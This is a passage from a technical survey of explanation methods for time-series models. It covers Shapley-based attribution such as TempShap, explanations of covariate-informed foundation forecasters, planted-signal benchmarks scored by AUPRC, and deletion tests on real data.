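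Suppose a forecaster predicts the sum of the two readings in its window $(2, 1)$, a reading that is left out is replaced by 0, and the actual outcome is 4. The payoff, which is the negative squared error, is −16 with no readings, −4 with only the first, −9 with only the second and −1 with both.

| Order of return | Credit for the first reading | Credit for the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 12 | 3 |
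| Second, then first | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 10 | 5 |

The formula agrees. The errors are 4 and 1, so the scores are 2 × 5 = 10 and 1 × 5 = 5.

If the payoff is the forecast itself, even the reverse order is unnecessary for a linear model. Restoring a cell always changes the forecast by the cell's slope times its distance from the replacement value, $\phi_c = w_c(x_c - x'_c)$, whichever cells were restored before it. In the example this gives 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, which add up to the forecast of 3. Zhao and colleagues compared this formula with sampled Shapley values on three real DLinear forecasters, which are linear models, and found a correlation of 1.00.

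For a linear model, an error payoff multiplies every forecast-based score in a window by the same factor, $e_0 + e_1$. If the outcome had been 1 instead of 4, the factor would have been 1 − 2 = −1, and both readings would have had negative scores because together they pushed the forecast too high. If the outcome had been 1.5, the forecast would have been as far above it as the replacement forecast was below it, so both readings would have scored zero even though together they moved the forecast by 3.

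For other networks, pairing makes the estimates more accurate, but not exact. Zhao and colleagues compared one pair of orders with a reference of 128 pairs. In five of six nonlinear cases, the typical error was 6% to 24% of the size of the scores, compared with 36% to 60% for two independent orders. In the sixth, a transformer that forecasts exchange rates, the error was 175% with one pair and 26% with 64 pairs.

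### What TempShap recovers

In one artificial test with 24 time steps, numbered from 0 at the oldest, the outcome depended on one variable around step 9 and on another around step 17. The table shows where each method centred its scores for the two variables. PAX-TS (Kreuzer and colleagues, 2025), which is not a Shapley method, perturbs single readings at several scales and records how the forecast changes.

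| Method | Unit | First signal (true centre 9) | Second signal (true centre 17) | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WindowSHAP | Block of time steps | – | – | 25,000 | 0.2 s |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Group of variables in a segment | 13.0 | 11.5 | 800 | 64.2 s |
| PAX-TS | Cell | 9.4 | 15.2 | 111,000 | 0.7 s |
| TempShap | Cell | 9.4 | 16.4 | 111,000 | 0.5 s |

Both of TempShap's estimates are shifted toward 11.5, the centre of a flat profile, as they would be if a little of the credit were spread evenly over the window. GroupSegment-SHAP produces an essentially flat profile and is the slowest method, because forming the groups takes far longer than running the model. WindowSHAP does not score individual variables, so it cannot show which signal belongs to which variable.

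Another test used two variables that were noisy copies of one signal. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the error grew when they removed both, then calculated the share of that increase each method credited to the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, TempShap credited 104% and removing one cell at a time credited 50%, because the remaining copy still supplied the signal. At a correlation of 0.20, the shares were 72% and 84%, but they varied too much between runs for the difference to be meaningful.

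The 104% is reassuring, but it is not guaranteed by the Shapley formula, which fixes the total over all players but not the share of any pair. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole variables as players, the pair received about 347% of its joint value. Removing a variable's whole history at once creates stranger inputs than removing scattered cells, and the Shapley values also average over different sets of players.

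The deletion results should be read with more caution. Zhao and colleagues ranked cells on 24 test windows, then deleted them in that order from 24 other windows and measured how quickly the forecasts deteriorated. They used the same nine combinations of dataset and model as in their test of replacement values, with three training runs of each. With deleted cells set to the training mean, TempShap's ranking beat the ranking from one-at-a-time removal in 26 of the 27 runs and the PAX-TS ranking in 24. The margins were tiny on the dataset of electricity transformer readings.

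Much of the advantage comes from using the sign of the scores. A signed ranking deletes the helpful cells first and leaves the harmful ones, which mislead the model. When ranked by absolute size, the same scores beat one-at-a-time removal in only 16 runs. The advantage also disappears when the test fills deleted cells with values that are plausible given the remaining ones. TempShap's signed ranking then won 11 of 27 runs against one-at-a-time removal and 3 against PAX-TS, and the unsigned version had the best median score. TempShap still won only 5 of 18 runs without the dataset where the fill worked badly, so errors in the fill do not explain this result. TempShap computes its scores by filling in means, so the first test probably favours it.

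TempShap's payoff needs the actual outcome, so it can explain an error after the fact but not a forecast that someone has to act on now. Using the forecast as the payoff removes this limit, but the attributions then no longer show whether a reading made the forecast more accurate. On the real datasets, switching payoffs moved the centres of the profiles by at most 0.3 steps and changed the top-ranked variable in one case of nine.

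Separate scores for each horizon show changes in the ranking of variables that a single score would hide. On the weather data, the ranking by scores accumulated over the horizons kept changing until hour 16 for a recurrent network and hour 17 for a transformer, but settled by hour 2 for the linear model.

NVExplain computes a matrix of lags against horizons faster than TimeSHAP. On the forecasting foundation model MOMENT, it took 2 to 15 seconds per dataset, against 20 to 159 for TimeSHAP, and it passed the deletion test for at least as many horizons as TimeSHAP on all four datasets. TimeSHAP's pass rate ranged from 44% to 99%, compared with 7% to 17% for random scores. But NVExplain measures how far the model's internal state moves as the window slides forward, and weights these movements with a decay that is slower for longer horizons. The formula fixes this decay in advance, so the differences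 between horizons in the matrix do not come from the model.

### Models that can do without an input

Some forecasting foundation models accept histories of any length and any number of covariates, which are additional series, such as temperature, that may help the forecast. These models can therefore run with inputs left out, without replacement values. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) use this to compute Shapley values in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*.

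They explained day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in south-west Germany from two such models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. The inputs form seven groups: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, everything older, a holiday indicator, temperature and sunshine. Seven groups have only $2^7 = 128$ subsets, so they could compute the groups' Shapley values exactly. An explanation took 5 seconds with Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes with TabPFN-TS.

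The way to withhold a group depends on where it lies:

- For the oldest readings, shorten the history.
- For readings in the middle or at the end, mark them as missing (Chronos-2) or drop their rows (TabPFN-TS).
- For a covariate, leave out the whole series.
- If nothing is left, use the mean past demand as the forecast.

Chronos-2 still fills in missing values internally, setting them to zero and adding a marker that distinguishes them from real zeros. The approach therefore relies on the model having learned to handle large gaps sensibly.

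For Chronos-2, each of the four periods of past demand received between 20% and 24% of the total attribution, and the three covariates together received 11%. Hertel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that recent readings matter, since one day scored almost as much as all the older history. The shares could also be similar because the periods contain the same daily and weekly cycles. When one period is withheld, the model forecasts from the others, so withholding resembles conditional replacement. Whichever period enters first supplies the cycles, so the periods share the credit for them. The shares therefore do not show how much the model uses each period when all four are present.

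The covariate scores are easier to check against what engineers know. On cold days, colder weather than the day before raised the demand forecast. More sunshine lowered it almost linearly, because solar panels on customers' premises reduce demand on the grid. On 7 January, the first working day after the holidays, the holiday indicator raised the forecast, but the previous day's low demand pulled it down, and the forecast came out too low. The weather inputs were reconstructions of the actual weather. With real weather forecasts, the model might be less accurate and these covariates might play a smaller role.

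*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two more models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, and to nine hourly series on traffic, public transport, energy and water, to study how models take in calendar information. One way to supply this information is a covariate that gives, for each forecast hour, the average past value at the same hour and type of day. One or two such covariates and the four periods of history give 32 or 64 subsets. The calendar received 20% to 34% of the attribution on holidays and at most 14% on other days.

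TimesFM-3 would have interpolated across the withheld readings, which leaks information about them, so Kreusel and colleagues passed the gaps to the model's internal mask instead. They chose not to recompute the calendar averages, which come from the full history, when they withheld part of it, so the covariate still carries some of the past into subsets that are supposed to lack it. Another choice reduces the calendar's credit. When a subset contains no history, the forecast is the plain average, so the covariate gets no credit when it enters before all four periods, which happens in one order out of five.

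The scores helped to explain why TiRex-2 forecast far too much traffic in Madrid on one holiday. The model received separate averages for weekdays and for holidays as covariates, and the attributions show the two almost cancelling each other. When a single covariate replaced them and treated holidays as an eighth day of the week, the model's average error on holidays across the nine series fell from 2.10 to 1.26, in units of the typical error of repeating last week's value.

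A covariate can have a high share without improving the forecast. On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 gave the calendar more weight than Chronos-2 did, yet TimesFM-3's error rose from 0.602 without covariates to 0.633 with the two separate averages. The payoff in these calculations is the forecast, so the scores measure how far an input moves the forecast in either direction. Deciding whether to keep an input calls for a payoff based on the error, like TempShap's.

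### Which lags matter in a single series

For a series with one variable, the question narrows to which lags the forecaster relies on over a whole test period. Cardenas and colleagues also use an error payoff, the average improvement in squared error relative to a forecast made from the series mean. They compute the Shapley value of each lag and divide by the total so that the shares add up to 1. Because they average before computing the Shapley values, they go through the subsets once for the test period instead of once for every window.

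They fill in a missing lag with the model's own one-step forecast of it. For the forecaster that repeats the latest reading, this means carrying the previous value forward. The filled series is plausible only if the model forecasts well, and Cardenas and colleagues warn that a poor model can produce misleading scores.

In a simulated series where each value depended nonlinearly on those 1, 12 and 13 steps back, exactly these lags stood out in a neural network's scores. The same lags stood out for a classical seasonal model of monthly airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. For a neural network trained on the passenger data, lag 9 stood out as well. Cardenas and colleagues trust the classical model more and say that the network forecasts less well, but in their appendix the network has the lower test error (0.51 versus 0.57). Lag 9 may therefore be an artefact of the network or a dependence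 that the classical model misses.

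## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

No one can look up which readings a network trained on hospital records used, so researchers also test attribution methods on artificial series, where they know the location of the informative pattern because they put it there. TempShap's test with two signals, around steps 9 and 17, was a small example. Larger tests of this kind supply much of the evidence about which methods work on time series, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks.

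### Building a test

A planted-signal test usually has four steps:

1. Generate background series, such as random noise.
2. Add a pattern that differs between the classes, and record which cells it occupies.
3. Train a network to tell the classes apart, and check its accuracy on new series.
4. Run the attribution method on the network and compare its scores with the recorded cells.

Baer and colleagues built eight datasets this way. They added a constant, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave or a ramp to 150 steps of noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes differed either in the height of the pattern (1 or 2) or in its length (30 or 60 steps). The pattern's position was random, so a network couldn't use it to tell the classes apart.

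Most research groups have written their own code for these steps. Baer's *xaitimesynth* package, released in 2026, offers a shared version. The user describes the background and the pattern for each class, and the package returns the series with a table marking the planted cells. It can also place patterns in chosen variables of a multivariate series. It scores attributions that the user supplies but does not compute them.

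### Scoring a map

The usual score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). As steps are picked in ranked order, precision is the share of the picked steps that carry signal, and recall is the share of the signal steps found so far. For example, a method might rank the two signal steps in a ten-step series first and fourth. After the first pick, precision is 1 and recall is ½. After the fourth, precision is 2/4 and recall is 1. Averaging the two precisions, which is one way to compute the area, gives 0.75.

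A random ranking gets about $p$, the share of steps that carry signal, so raw scores from different datasets aren't comparable. Baer and colleagues rescale the score so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}' = \frac{\mathrm{AUPRC} - p}{1 - p}$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.375 in the datasets with 30-step patterns, where 20% of the steps carry signal, and 0.167 in those with 60-step patterns, where 40% do.

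After the correction, a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the share of signal steps, but scores in between are only roughly comparable. For example, a method might always rank half of the signal steps first and order everything else at random. In long series, its raw AUPRC is 0.67 when 20% of the steps are signal and 0.78 when 40% are. The corrected scores are 0.59 and 0.63, which are much closer but not equal.

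AUROC, the probability that a signal cell outranks an ordinary one, needs no such correction because a random ranking scores 0.5 on average, however rare the signal is. But it overstates a method's performance when signal is rare. If one cell in 240 carries the signal and a method ranks it fourth, AUROC is 0.987. AUPRC is 0.25 by the calculation above, and 0.125 by the trapezoid rule that Leung and colleagues use, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines.

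The *xaitimesynth* package also includes several simpler measures. One is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the planted window, and another is whether the highest score lies there. A map with one correct peak and noise everywhere else would pass the second check but do badly on the first.

Averaged over Baer and colleagues' published results, the corrected AUPRC is 0.30 for the plain gradient, 0.28 for Integrated Gradients and 0.22 for occlusion. The scores differed more between their two networks than between methods, averaging 0.19 for ResNet and 0.34 for InceptionTime, even though both are convolutional. In seven of the eight datasets, scores were higher for the class with the taller or longer pattern, so an average over classes can hide poor explanations for one of them.

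### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues had found a similar effect of the network in a much larger benchmark, with ten designs of 50 variables and 50 time steps each.

| Design | What separates the classes | Cells with signal |
|---|---|---|
| Box, fixed or moving | A block of cells is 1 higher in one class and 1 lower in the other | More than 35%, or under 10% in a small version |
| Rare time, fixed or moving | The same change, in most variables for a few steps | Under 5% |
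| Rare variable, fixed or moving | The same change, in a few variables for most steps | Under 5% |
| Position, in time or among variables | Where the block lies | Not stated |

They generated each design with seven kinds of background, including plain noise, autocorrelated series and noisy waves, which gave 70 datasets. They trained an LSTM, the modified LSTM with input-cell attention, a TCN and a transformer on these datasets. They then ran ten attribution methods and a control that shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method. The reported results come only from networks with more than 95% accuracy.

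Cells with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores, so the researchers removed the cells that together held a given share of the total attribution, not a fixed number of cells. They replaced the removed cells with fresh draws from the background process, which they had written themselves. This kept the altered series close to the training data, which simple deletion does not ensure.

At each level of removal, precision and recall were computed with every cell weighted by its attribution score. This weighting raises recall for maps that concentrate their scores on a few signal cells. For example, if three cells carry signal, with scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the method selects only the first, ordinary recall is ⅓ but weighted recall is 0.9.

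Methods found the informative time steps better than the informative variables, a weakness that Temporal Saliency Rescaling is designed to correct. On variables alone, recall was very high and precision was very low.

The type of network affected precision and recall the most, and no attribution method clearly stood out. For the ordinary LSTM, removing the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy no faster than removing cells in random order, whichever method supplied the scores. An analyst with an LSTM would therefore gain little from trying a second or third general-purpose method.

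Ismail and colleagues traced the problem to the mixing of time and variables. They fed 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits to a TCN in different shapes. The maps were readable when the network received a digit as one variable with 784 steps, but not when it received 28 variables with 28 steps. When an ordinary image network treated the middle-box data as a picture, the highest scores also fell on the right cells. The researchers caution that this does not mean time series should be treated as images, since doing so often makes the model less accurate. They do not identify the mathematical cause.

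### One spike in three variables

The benchmark assigns one label to a whole window. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for models that update their prediction at every time step, and Leung and colleagues later reused and extended those tests.

The Spike data come from the simulated test in the first section. Each series has three variables and 80 steps, and two of the variables also have a trend. The label switches to 1 at the first spike in one particular variable, so the right answer is the single cell containing that spike. Leung and colleagues added Delayed-Spike, in which the label changes two steps after the spike.

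In the State data, a hidden state switches between two values. The probability of a positive label depends on one variable in the first state and on another in the second. Tonekaboni and colleagues count a cell as correct only if it belongs to the relevant variable at a step where the state changes.

The table lists the raw AUPRC scores from both papers. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the input readings. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points, each between a noisy copy of the input and a reference input.

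| Method | Spike, Tonekaboni and colleagues | Spike, Leung and colleagues | Delayed-Spike, Leung and colleagues | State, Tonekaboni and colleagues | State, Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with values resampled from the data | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Occlusion with uniform random values | 0.894 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.171 | 0.230 |
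| Integrated Gradients | 0.671 | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.516 | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Dynamask | – | 0.503 | 0.502 | – | 0.278 |
| WinIT | – | 1.000 | 0.996 | – | 0.260 |

On Spike, simple occlusion with resampled values is hard to beat. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that the gradient methods score lower because they mark every spike in the relevant variable, not just the first. AUROC would be misleading here. In the same paper, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, got an AUROC of 0.926 but an AUPRC of 0.010.

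FIT and both kinds of occlusion failed with the two-step delay. FIT ranked the planted cell 168th of 240 on average, worse than the 120th place expected from a random order. WinIT, which compares a reading with later predictions as well as the current one, was almost unaffected. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also still worked, because a gradient can pass back through the two steps.

On State, FIT scores much higher than occlusion in both papers (0.171 against 0.025 in the first). Tonekaboni and colleagues also report results on Switch-Feature, a harder version with three states and smoother series, where FIT scored 0.159, occlusion with resampled values 0.048 and Integrated Gradients 0.045.

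FIT's lead depends partly on how Tonekaboni and colleagues define the right answer. In the State data, the probability depends on the relevant variable at every step, but the answer key contains only the moments of change. A method that marks this variable throughout therefore loses points, even though it correctly explains why the probability is high. The researchers say that attention and gradient methods behave this way. The key suits FIT, which looks for changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar's test, described in the section on learned masks, counts one of three variables as correct at every step, which suits methods that explain the current level.

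### When a blank map scores 0.5

Dynamask's 0.502 on Delayed-Spike could come from a map with almost no information, even though it looks like a middling result. Its masks are nearly binary, so many cells share the top score. The precision–recall curve starts at a recall of 0 and, by convention, a precision of 1. If the planted cell is in a very large tied group, the next point has a recall of 1 and a precision near 0. The trapezoid rule joins the two points with a straight line, and the area under it is just over a half. A map with the same score in every cell would also get just over a half.

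Leung and colleagues repeated the State calculation without the straight lines. Dynamask's score fell from 0.278 to 0.038, while WinIT's stayed at 0.26 and FIT's dropped slightly to 0.194. Ties also affect the average rank of the planted cells. Dynamask's average rank is 80 if tied cells all take the best rank in their group and 180 if they take the group's average rank, whereas WinIT's is 85 either way. Whether Dynamask scores better than WinIT on this dataset therefore depends on the rule for ties, which many papers do not mention.

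### The same test in two papers

DeepLIFT scored 0.520 on the Spike dataset in one paper and 0.887 in the other. The spread over repeated runs was about 0.1 in each, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The ranking of the methods also changed. Integrated Gradients scored higher than DeepLIFT in the first paper and clearly lower in the second, and occlusion with uniform random values fell from 0.894 to 0.187, with a spread of 0.332.

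Spike is a procedure for generating data rather than a fixed dataset, and each group trained its own recurrent network. The network, the simulated series and the settings of each method could all have affected the scores, and the published results don't allow a reader to separate these effects. DeepLIFT's AUPRC of 0.887 therefore applies to one network trained by one group, and copying it into another paper's table would make the comparison meaningless.

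Some results held up when a second group ran the tests. Occlusion with resampled values scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the Spike dataset, and FIT led the gradient and occlusion methods by a wide margin on the State dataset both times. Reproduced differences deserve more weight than a method's rank in any single table.

### Newer datasets

To test TimeX, Queen and colleagues built four datasets whose patterns are harder to find than a single spike, and later papers have reused several of them. In FreqShapes, the class depends on the direction of a repeated spike and how often it recurs. In SeqComb-UV, it depends on the combination of rising and falling stretches in one variable, and SeqComb-MV spreads those stretches over several variables. In LowVar, the clue is a stretch in which one variable changes unusually little. The table gives each method's raw AUPRC when explaining a transformer.

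| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 |

WinIT was almost perfect on the spike datasets and Integrated Gradients was not, but here Integrated Gradients beats WinIT on every dataset. The kind of pattern that carries the signal may explain part of the reversal. Dynamask, for example, removes values by replacing them with a moving average, which leaves a low-variance stretch with low variance, so the clue in LowVar would survive. Dynamask scored low on SeqComb-UV for a different reason. Nearly everything it marked there carried signal (0.88 for the area under the precision curve), but it marked very little of the signal (0.10 for recall).

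*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares its self-explaining classifier with twelve other methods on three of these datasets and on FreqSum, which comes from another benchmark. It also reports the score of random attributions, which the table uses as $p$ to correct the published averages, so a corrected score of 0 means chance performance.

| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
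|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| TimeX++ | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The correction matters for results such as KernelSHAP's raw 0.37 on FreqSum, where random scores get 0.35. Attention Tracing, in the last row, follows attention weights through a transformer and never scores above chance. This is stronger evidence against raw attention weights than the small tests of RETAIN. Grad-SAM, which weights attention by gradients, did much better, with raw scores between 0.54 and 0.67.

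TimeSliver's lead is large, but the comparison changes the network along with the method. Pandey and colleagues applied most of the other methods to a convolutional network and the two attention methods to a transformer, while TimeSliver explains only its own predictions. Since the type of network mattered so much in the 2020 benchmark, some of the lead may come from the network. An experiment in the paper also suggests this. When Pandey and colleagues replaced TimeSliver's symbolic version of the series with a projection of the raw readings, its accuracy stayed the same but its AUPRC fell by 17% on average.

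These scores are also not directly comparable with Queen and colleagues' scores on the multivariate datasets, because Pandey and colleagues score time steps and Queen and colleagues score cells. A step and a cell are the same in SeqComb-UV, which has only one variable, but Integrated Gradients still got a raw 0.58 in one paper and 0.36 in the other.

### Does the network use the planted signal?

A network, like the pump classifier in the first section, may rely on only part of the planted pattern, and a faithful explanation then loses points for leaving out the rest. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative cells.

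By a rough calculation, a network could classify most series correctly using very few of the informative cells. In the benchmark's box data with plain noise, each informative cell has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A network that averaged three such cells would classify 95.8% of the series correctly, and one that averaged ten would reach 99.9%. The ordinary box has more than 875 informative cells, so a perfectly faithful explanation of the three-cell network would mark only three of them and have a recall near zero. A trained network probably spreads its weights over more cells, because that lowers its training loss, but an accuracy above 95% does not prove that it does.

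In the position designs, a faithful explanation can also disagree with the answer key. If the block lies early in one class and late in the other, a network could check only the early stretch and choose the second class whenever it finds nothing there. The faithful explanation for a series of the second class is then the empty early stretch, which the answer key lists as noise.

The network may also learn a shortcut, and the level-shift data by Baer and colleagues may contain one. They raised 30 steps by 2 in one class and 60 steps in the other, then standardised the series. If they standardised each series separately, as their description suggests, the raised steps average 1.25 in the first class and 0.86 in the second, and the remaining steps average −0.31 and −0.57. Every step then carries some information about the class, although the answer key lists only the raised ones. This might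 partly explain why Integrated Gradients ranked the raised steps slightly worse than chance for the class with 60 raised steps.

Despite this risk, Baer considers such tests a useful sanity check for accurate networks. To check that only the planted pattern separates the classes, an experimenter can replace the planted window in each finished series with background noise, leave the rest unchanged, and train a new network on the result. If that network does better than chance, the data contain a shortcut.

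Another reply is to make the task so simple that a network can solve it in very few ways. Tonekaboni and colleagues kept the Spike rule simple for this reason, and their network reached an AUC of 0.99. Only the first spike in one variable reveals when the label changes, so a network that gets the timing right must respond to it. It is less clear what the network does afterwards. The label stays at 1, and a recurrent network has to remember this for the rest of the series. It might use later spikes in the same variable to refresh its memory. Gradient methods that mark those spikes would then describe the network correctly but get a lower score for doing so.

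Redundancy returns with harder patterns, because a network can recognise a rising stretch from a few of its readings. Queen and colleagues therefore treat precision as more important than recall on their datasets. On SeqComb-UV, even TimeX had an area under the recall curve of only 0.34, against 0.94 for precision. The low recall could mean that the network uses only a third of each stretch, or that TimeX misses most of what the network uses.

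### Models with known coefficients

The doubt disappears if the experimenter writes the model by hand. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tests eleven methods this way on three linear forecasters that take an earlier and a later reading. The first is the original forecaster from the section on dependence, which ignores the earlier reading. The second is the rewritten version, which contains the earlier reading but makes the same forecast as the first on every possible input. The third adds half of the earlier reading to the forecast, so it does depend on it.

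The table shows the average size of the score given to the earlier reading. By the paper's standard, this should be zero for the original and rewritten forecasters and positive for the forecaster that uses the reading. The methods ShapTime and TS-MULE also explain forecasts by altering stretches of the series.

| Method | Original (should be 0) | Uses the reading (should be positive) | Rewritten (should be 0) |
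|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

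The gradient and SHAP-type methods assign importance to the earlier reading in the rewritten forecaster, even though it doesn't affect the output for any possible input. FIT and WinIT avoid that error but miss the reading when it does affect the output (see the section on replacement values). An engineer who relied on FIT or WinIT to identify which lags a forecaster uses could therefore drop one that it needs.

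Even when the coefficients are known, people can disagree about what counts as an error. The gradient's 0.25 for the rewritten forecaster equals the size of the earlier reading's coefficient, so it correctly describes the model but not the data, and the paper counts it as an error. The middle column is less open to dispute because the forecaster there depends on the earlier reading by either standard.

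Dynamask is the only method that the paper marks as correct on all three forecasters, but this depends on counting its score of 0.01 as detecting a real influence. The paper counts the same score as a false influence for TS-MULE on the original forecaster. With any cut-off above 0.01, Dynamask would miss the real influence, as FIT and WinIT do, and TS-MULE would do as well as KernelSHAP.

WinIT's zeros also don't match its formula. The other scores in the table imply that the earlier reading has a standard deviation of 1 and that each reading is on average half the previous one, plus noise. If the latest reading's coefficient is 1 and the generator is accurate, we can calculate the scores WinIT should give. For the forecaster that uses the earlier reading, removing both readings changes the forecast by 1.13 on average and removing only the latest changes it by 0.80, so the earlier reading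 should score about 0.33. For the original forecaster, the same calculation gives 0.09, which would be a small error of the opposite kind. These results support the earlier suspicion about the generators, though running WinIT on a forecaster with a single output may also have produced the zeros.

The paper proposes extending the test to larger linear forecasters with many variables and lags. An experimenter would apply a cut-off to each method's scores to get a list of readings that influence the forecast, then count the missing or wrong entries. For a trained neural network, there is no exact list to compare against, so the paper suggests using the dependencies in the process that generated the data. It notes that a wrong entry could then mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the network never learned the dependency.

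## Tests that delete inputs from real data

A deletion test overwrites input readings and measures how much the model's output changes. If an attribution map correctly identifies the readings the model relies on, overwriting them should change the output more than overwriting others. The test needs no planted signal or model with known coefficients, so it works on any recording, and researchers commonly use it to compare attribution methods on real series.

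### How the test works

1. Compute the attributions for a test window and rank its cells.
2. Overwrite the highest-ranked cells with a replacement value, all at once or a few at a time.
3. Run the unchanged model on the altered window and record its output.
4. Average over many windows and compare the result with that of another ranking, ideally a random one.

Some researchers measure the fall in accuracy or AUC, while others measure the change in predicted probability. Jang and colleagues object to accuracy because it depends on the true labels. If a pump classifier relies on a misleading sensor, a faithful map marks that sensor. Deleting it may make the classifier more accurate, so the faithful map scores poorly. Measuring the change in predicted probability avoids this problem.

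Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, ran one of the first such tests on time series and warned that replacing a reading with zero can be a problem because a zero can itself indicate an anomaly. The follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), also overwrote whole intervals around the readings marked as important. Changing single points cannot show whether a classifier has learned dependencies over time.

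### Neighbours that repeat the deleted reading

Intervals also help with redundancy, because the neighbours of a deleted reading often still carry its information. Leung and colleagues compared three rules for deciding how much to overwrite:

- END copies the last value before the marked reading over everything that follows in that variable. Tonekaboni and colleagues had used this rule.
- STD starts in the same way but stops when the original series has moved more than one standard deviation away from the marked reading.
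- STD-BAL applies STD to one marked reading after another, in order of importance, until it has overwritten a fixed number of cells.

Take hourly temperatures of 37, 37, 39, 39, 39, 37, 37 and 37 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. An attribution method marks the first 39.

| Rule | Hours overwritten | Fever left in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Marked reading only | 3 | Hours 4 and 5 |
| END | 3 to 8 | None |
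| STD | 3 to 5 | None |

END favours methods that mark early readings. In hospital data with 28 variables and 48 hours, marking the second hour of every variable overwrites 1,316 of the 1,344 cells, while marking the last hour overwrites only 28. STD reduces this imbalance, and STD-BAL overwrites a fixed number of cells. STD-BAL has its own bias, however, because a signal that lasts many hours quickly reaches that limit, so the test removes less of the information.

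Leung and colleagues tested attribution methods on a model that predicts death in hospital and has an AUC of 0.81. For each patient, they selected the 50 readings that each method scored highest. Under END, the AUC fell by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.082 with Dynamask, 0.073 with FIT, about 0.067 with each of the two kinds of occlusion, 0.021 with DeepLIFT and 0.020 with Integrated Gradients. Under STD, it fell by 0.076 with WinIT.

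WinIT stayed first under all three rules, but the gradient methods' ranking relative to FIT and occlusion changed. Integrated Gradients marked mostly the latest hours, probably because gradients vanish as they propagate back to earlier ones, so END overwrote few cells for it. WinIT's lead also calls for some caution because its scores come from replacing a variable over several consecutive steps, which is close to what these rules do.

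### Sixteen ways to overwrite a reading

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, varied the replacement value more widely. They combined seven attribution methods with 16 replacement strategies, nine that change single readings and seven that change stretches a tenth as long as the series. For each window, they overwrote increasing numbers of the top-ranked readings, up to three quarters of them, and recorded whether the predicted class changed. The table shows some of the results for FordA, a two-class dataset of sensor recordings with 500 readings each, as the number of changed predictions among 3,601 series.

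| Replacement | Gradient | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, single readings | 1,744 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| Implausibly low value, single readings | 1,743 | 1,636 | 1,743 |
| Zero, stretches | 1,743 | 1,807 | 1,743 |
| Implausibly low value, stretches | 2,088 | 1,639 | 2,049 |

Occlusion ranks first when deleted inputs are replaced with zeros and last when they are replaced with implausibly low values. Schlegel and Keim conclude that one replacement strategy is not enough to compare attribution methods, and recommend combining several.

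When the test changes single readings, the number of series whose prediction changes is within three of 1,743 for nearly every method other than occlusion. That is close to the size of FordA's smaller class, about 1,754 series. On the similar dataset FordB, the recurring number is 1,777, and the smaller class has about 1,774 series. This is probably because the network assigns any heavily damaged series to one class. Every series of the other class then changes its prediction eventually, whichever map chose the readings, and series already in that class never do. Schlegel and Keim suspect something similar on FordB, where they think the network recognises one class and puts everything else into the other.

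They recommend KernelSHAP when time allows and the plain gradient when it does not. On the two Ford datasets, though, these methods did better only when the test overwrote stretches of readings. Such a test may favour maps that mark scattered readings. If a stretch of 50 is overwritten for each marked reading, five readings far apart can cause 250 to be overwritten, while five neighbouring ones affect only about 54. The networks had also overfitted, with 99% accuracy in training and 89% or 70% on new series, and the test used the training series.

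### Deleting the least important readings too

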